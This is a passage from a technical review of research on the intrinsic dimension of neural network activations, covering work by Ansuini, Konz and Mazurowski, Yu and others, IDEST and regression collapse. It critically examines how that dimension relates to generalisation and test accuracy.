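This shape comes from training. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the dimension stayed low and nearly constant from layer to layer. The trained activations also form curved sets. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18, while principal component analysis needed about 200 directions to capture 90% of the variance.

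Like an image generator, a layer cannot add dimensions to its input, so the initial rise must come from the estimates.

Ansuini and colleagues suggest that differences in brightness and contrast dominate the distances between images and hide other variation. To test this, they added a large random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, the same for all its pixels. This adds at most one dimension, but the TwoNN estimate for the images fell from about 13 to about 3. A small network showed no initial rise in dimension when trained on the original digits, but it did when trained on the altered ones, and it still reached about 98% accuracy. Its early layers seem to have removed the differences in brightness, so the estimate could again reflect the remaining variation.

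*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives a similar explanation. Multiplying one coordinate of a manifold by a large enough factor makes the measured dimension 1, so a network that undoes the stretching seems to add dimensions. In convolutional networks trained on the paper's synthetic data, the measured dimension fell steadily with depth.

How the dimension changes across layers also depends on what the network learns to do. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* examines iGPT, an image generator trained without labels. The intrinsic dimension of its representations reaches a minimum in the middle of the network, where an image's nearest neighbours tend to belong to the same ImageNet class. In classifiers such as ResNet-152, images group by class only near the output.

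### The last hidden layer and test accuracy

Ansuini and colleagues then compared the 14 networks at the last hidden layer, just before the classification step. They estimated its dimension from about 2,000 training images drawn from all 1,000 classes. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, and networks with a lower dimension made fewer errors on the test set. The correlation between dimension and top-5 error, the share of test images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses, was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. They conclude that the dimension could help researchers judge how well a network generalises when they have no test set.

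A sample of 2,000 images from 1,000 classes has about two images per class. More than 40% of the images have fewer than two others of their own class, so at least one of the two neighbours that TwoNN uses for them must come from another class. The estimate therefore reflects how the network arranges its classes relative to one another, as well as how images vary within a class.

The correlation also depends on comparing different architectures. When Ansuini and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 50 random starting points, the correlation between the last layer's dimension and accuracy was −0.003. They attribute this to the small differences in accuracy between the 50 networks, and infer that the correlation across the 14 networks comes mostly from architecture. Among the five ResNets, for example, the deeper ones are more accurate, so anything that changes steadily with depth would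 correlate with their accuracy.

Ansuini and colleagues tested more directly what determines the representation dimension by assigning the MNIST labels to images at random and training their small network until it fitted all of them. The network could only memorise these labels, so its test accuracy was no better than guessing. The dimension, which had fallen in the layers towards the output with the correct labels, now rose in the second half of the network and almost reached the number of output units. The images were the same, so the difference came from the labels and the training they required.

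Dimension can also change as a network begins to overfit. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that, when some labels are wrong, the last layer's dimension falls and then rises as the network fits the errors, while test accuracy rises and then falls. However, a rise in dimension is not a reliable sign of overfitting. When Ansuini and colleagues tracked a VGG-16 during training on CIFAR-10, the dimension of its last hidden layer dropped sharply and then slowly increased without substantial overfitting.

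### Does the data's dimension limit that of the activations?

Konz and Mazurowski connect the two dimensions by applying the nearest-neighbour bound twice. They split the network into an encoder, which maps an image to the activations of the last hidden layer, and a final layer, which maps those activations to a prediction. The distance from a test image's activations to the nearest training image's activations should shrink as n^(-1/d'), where d' is the representation dimension. If the prediction and the true label change gradually with the activations, the test loss is at most of that order.

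Their bound omits the final layer's Lipschitz constant because they treat this layer as a sigmoid, whose output never changes by more than its input. This step is doubtful because a real final layer first multiplies the activations by trained weights, which can be large.

They then treat both upper bounds as if they were equalities for the same loss:

K × n^(-1/d) ≈ n^(-1/d').

Here d is the dimension of the images, d' is the dimension of the activations, and K is the larger of the Lipschitz constants of the network and the true labelling function. If K is at most 1, it follows that d' is at most about d, but only if two upper bounds on the same quantity are treated as equal, which they need not be. K also depends on the units of the pixel values. Dividing every pixel value by 10,000 would raise a typical label sharpness for medical images from 2.5 × 10^-4 to 2.5 and reverse the inequality,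 without changing either dimension.

The conclusion still holds for true dimensions, for the simpler reason that a layer cannot increase the dimension of its input. Estimated dimensions can increase from one layer to the next, as they do in the early layers of Ansuini and colleagues' networks. In Konz and Mazurowski's maximum-likelihood estimates for their six networks and 11 datasets, the last hidden layer usually had a lower dimension than the training images. Test loss generally rose with the representation dimension, much as it had with the dimension of the images.

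### A bound based on activations

Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, derive a bound that applies to any layer of a trained network. They compare the average loss over n images with the expected loss over all possible images. Leaving out smaller terms, the difference is at most about

L × C × n^(-1/(d'+ε)),

plus a term for how poorly the activations determine the label. Here d' is the dimension of the layer's activations, ε is an arbitrarily small number and C is a constant.

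The power of n comes from the Wasserstein distance between the activations of n images and the full distribution of activations, which shrinks faster as n grows when d' is low. The factor L measures how much a change in the activations can change the loss. It combines the Lipschitz constant of the remaining layers with that of the best possible predictor. No layers remain after the output, so the network's own contribution to L becomes a constant there. Yu and colleagues give this as the reason the dimension of the final layer predicts generalisation so well.

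The bound treats the trained network as fixed and the n images as a fresh random sample, so it doesn't cover the images on which the network was trained. Yu and colleagues measure dimension on held-out images because the network's weights depend on the training set. For a fixed network with a bounded loss, the average loss over n fresh images approaches the expected loss at a rate of about 1/√n, whatever the dimension. With 10,000 images, 1/√n is 0.01, while n^(-1/10) is 0.40. The bound is therefore weaker than this elementary result even for fresh images, and it doesn't explain why low-dimensional activations should reduce the gap between training and test error.

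In experiments, Yu and colleagues took ResNets of 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and analysed each class in each network separately, giving 50 points for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100. Classes with a higher final-layer dimension tended to have a larger generalisation gap and a larger Wasserstein distance between two held-out sets of activations. The main text defines the gap as the difference between training and test loss, but the appendix describes a difference between validation and test loss. If the appendix is right, the gap measures how loss varies between two sets of unseen images, not generalisation from the training set.

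The relationship became stronger as Yu and colleagues increased the number of neighbours k in the estimate, up to 500 for CIFAR-10 classes with 500 images each, where a neighbourhood includes the whole class. They conclude that the global dimension of a class is more informative than its local dimension. But an estimate at this scale mostly reflects how the whole class is spread out, and is weak evidence of the number of directions in which nearby points vary, which is what d means in the theorems.

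In ResNet-152, the correlation between dimension and error was weak in the early layers and rose sharply after layer 140, so dimension predicts error best near the network's output. This pattern would also arise if low dimension were mainly a sign that the network had separated the classes well.

Yu and colleagues also tested 10 ConvNeXt image classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies from 82.9% to 88.6%, and 12 language models. The language models' accuracies ranged from 60% to 91.5% on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Again, lower dimension went with higher accuracy. But the models differ in size and training data, either of which could affect both dimension and accuracy.

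### Narrowing a layer

To change the representation dimension directly, Yu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six layers of weights and reduced the width of the third hidden layer from 100 units to 10. The dataset was CIFAR-10 according to the main text but MNIST according to the appendix, where the input size of 784 matches MNIST.

The dimension of the layer's activations fell steadily as the layer became narrower, but the generalisation gap did not. Yu and colleagues explain this by the network's Lipschitz constant, the other factor in their bound. They estimated an upper limit on this constant by finding the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector and multiplying these factors together. The limit rose as the layer narrowed, especially at small widths, which may have cancelled the benefit of the lower dimension.

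That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the product can be far above the true Lipschitz constant, and narrowing a layer also restricts which functions the network can represent. The experiment does show that lowering the representation dimension is not enough to improve generalisation. The correlations between networks, however strong, cannot test this, because they come from comparisons in which nobody set the dimension.

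### Networks trained without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled images, for example by teaching it to produce similar activations for two altered versions of the same picture. Researchers usually judge the result with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the frozen activations using labels. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) proposes the intrinsic dimension of the activations as a measure that takes fewer resources and needs no labels.

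Mordacq and colleagues estimate dimension from the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. For n points on a d-dimensional manifold, the tree's total length grows as n^((d−1)/d), so adding points hardly changes the length on a curve but increases it as √n on a surface. They compute the tree for samples of increasing size, plot the logarithm of its length against log n and find the slope m. The estimated dimension is 1/(1 − m).

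This method doesn't require the density to be constant around each point. It works on points spaced evenly along a helix, where TwoNN diverges. But at high dimension, a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot. A slope of 0.95 gives d = 20, while 0.96 gives d = 25.

Mordacq and colleagues applied it to 33 pretrained models, using 50,000 images. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between dimension and linear-probe accuracy was −0.74 (Spearman) or −0.55 (Kendall). The Kendall figure means that the model with the lower dimension was more accurate in about 78% of pairs. The dimension measured on ImageNet also predicted accuracy on other datasets, including CIFAR-10 and two collections of wildlife photographs. Models that learn from images paired with text, such as CLIP, deviated most from the trend.

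A stricter test is to choose between versions of one model trained with different settings, since these share an architecture and a dataset. The table compares the ImageNet linear-probe accuracy of the version with the lowest intrinsic dimension with that of the version with the highest *effective rank*, which measures how evenly the activations spread over flat directions.

| Training method | Range across settings | Lowest dimension | Highest effective rank |
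|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5% to 69.1% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| DINO | 48.4% to 69.1% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| I-JEPA | 49.0% to 66.5% | 66.4% | 61.9% |

Choosing settings by dimension avoided the worst ones in all three cases and came close to the best for I-JEPA. It was less useful for distinguishing models with similar accuracy. When only VICReg's learning rate varied, accuracies ranged from 62.2% to 66.5%, and the model with the lowest dimension reached 62.3%.

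During DINO's training, the intrinsic dimension of the activations fell, but their effective rank rose, meaning they spread across more linear directions. Mordacq and colleagues suggest that good networks compress images onto a low-dimensional set that curves through many directions of the activation space.

### When lower dimension is worse

Lowering the dimension of a network's representations does not always improve generalisation. In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) found that common forms of regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage overfitting, all lowered the last layer's dimension in image classifiers. With too much regularisation, however, accuracy on unseen images fell while the dimension kept falling and training accuracy stayed near perfect. They attribute this drop in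 accuracy to earlier layers becoming worse at extracting features from the data.

The same researchers found a case that fits the usual pattern. In *grokking*, a network fits its training examples long before it can predict new ones, then suddenly improves from random to perfect accuracy. The last layer's dimension dropped sharply at the same moment, though the timing doesn't show which change caused the other.

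The relation between dimension and test error can reverse when a network predicts continuous quantities instead of classes. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the movements of simulated robots and lists of numbers derived from images. When the last layer's activations had a lower dimension than the target values, test error was high, and it fell as the activations' dimension rose.

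This is because a smooth function cannot map a one-dimensional curve onto a whole surface, so activations with fewer dimensions than the targets can't reproduce all the targets. This limit does not apply to class labels, because a finite set of labels has dimension 0.

When training examples were few or the targets were noisy, test error was lowest where the activations and the targets had about the same dimension. With plentiful, clean data, such as 50,000 MNIST images with targets computed by another network, test error continued to fall as the dimension of the activations rose above that of the targets. Dong and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational, because they changed the dimension through weight decay, network depth and *dropout* (randomly switching off units during training), and these changes may affect generalisation in other ways.

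### What activations reveal about the images

Pope and colleagues' claim is about the dimension of the images, and most results about activations can't be used to test it. Ansuini and colleagues used ImageNet images for all 14 of their networks, and Mordacq and colleagues did the same for the 33 models in their main comparison. Because the images had the same dimension for every network, that dimension cannot explain why some networks were more accurate than others. Konz and Mazurowski did vary the dataset, but a higher representation dimension in their experiments could mean either that the images were more complex or that the network had learned the task less well.

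Activations provide some information about the dimension of the images, because a layer's true dimension cannot exceed that of its input. Huang and colleagues applied TwoNN to the pixels of koala and butterfly images and obtained estimates of about 31 and 36. These were two of the seven classes that Ansuini and colleagues studied, and the average estimate over all seven reached 100 to 120 in the early layers of the VGG networks and ResNets. Ansuini and colleagues regard values above about 20 as lower bounds, since TwoNN tends to underestimate high dimensions.

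If these estimates are right, photographs of a single class vary in more than 100 ways, over twice the highest estimate that Pope and colleagues published for all of ImageNet. They are not conclusive, because folds in the set of activations could have made them too high, but they agree with the higher estimates that Huang and colleagues obtained after adjusting the contrast of the koala pictures. Early layers probably magnify variation that hardly affects the pixel distances between images, and later layers then discard most of it.
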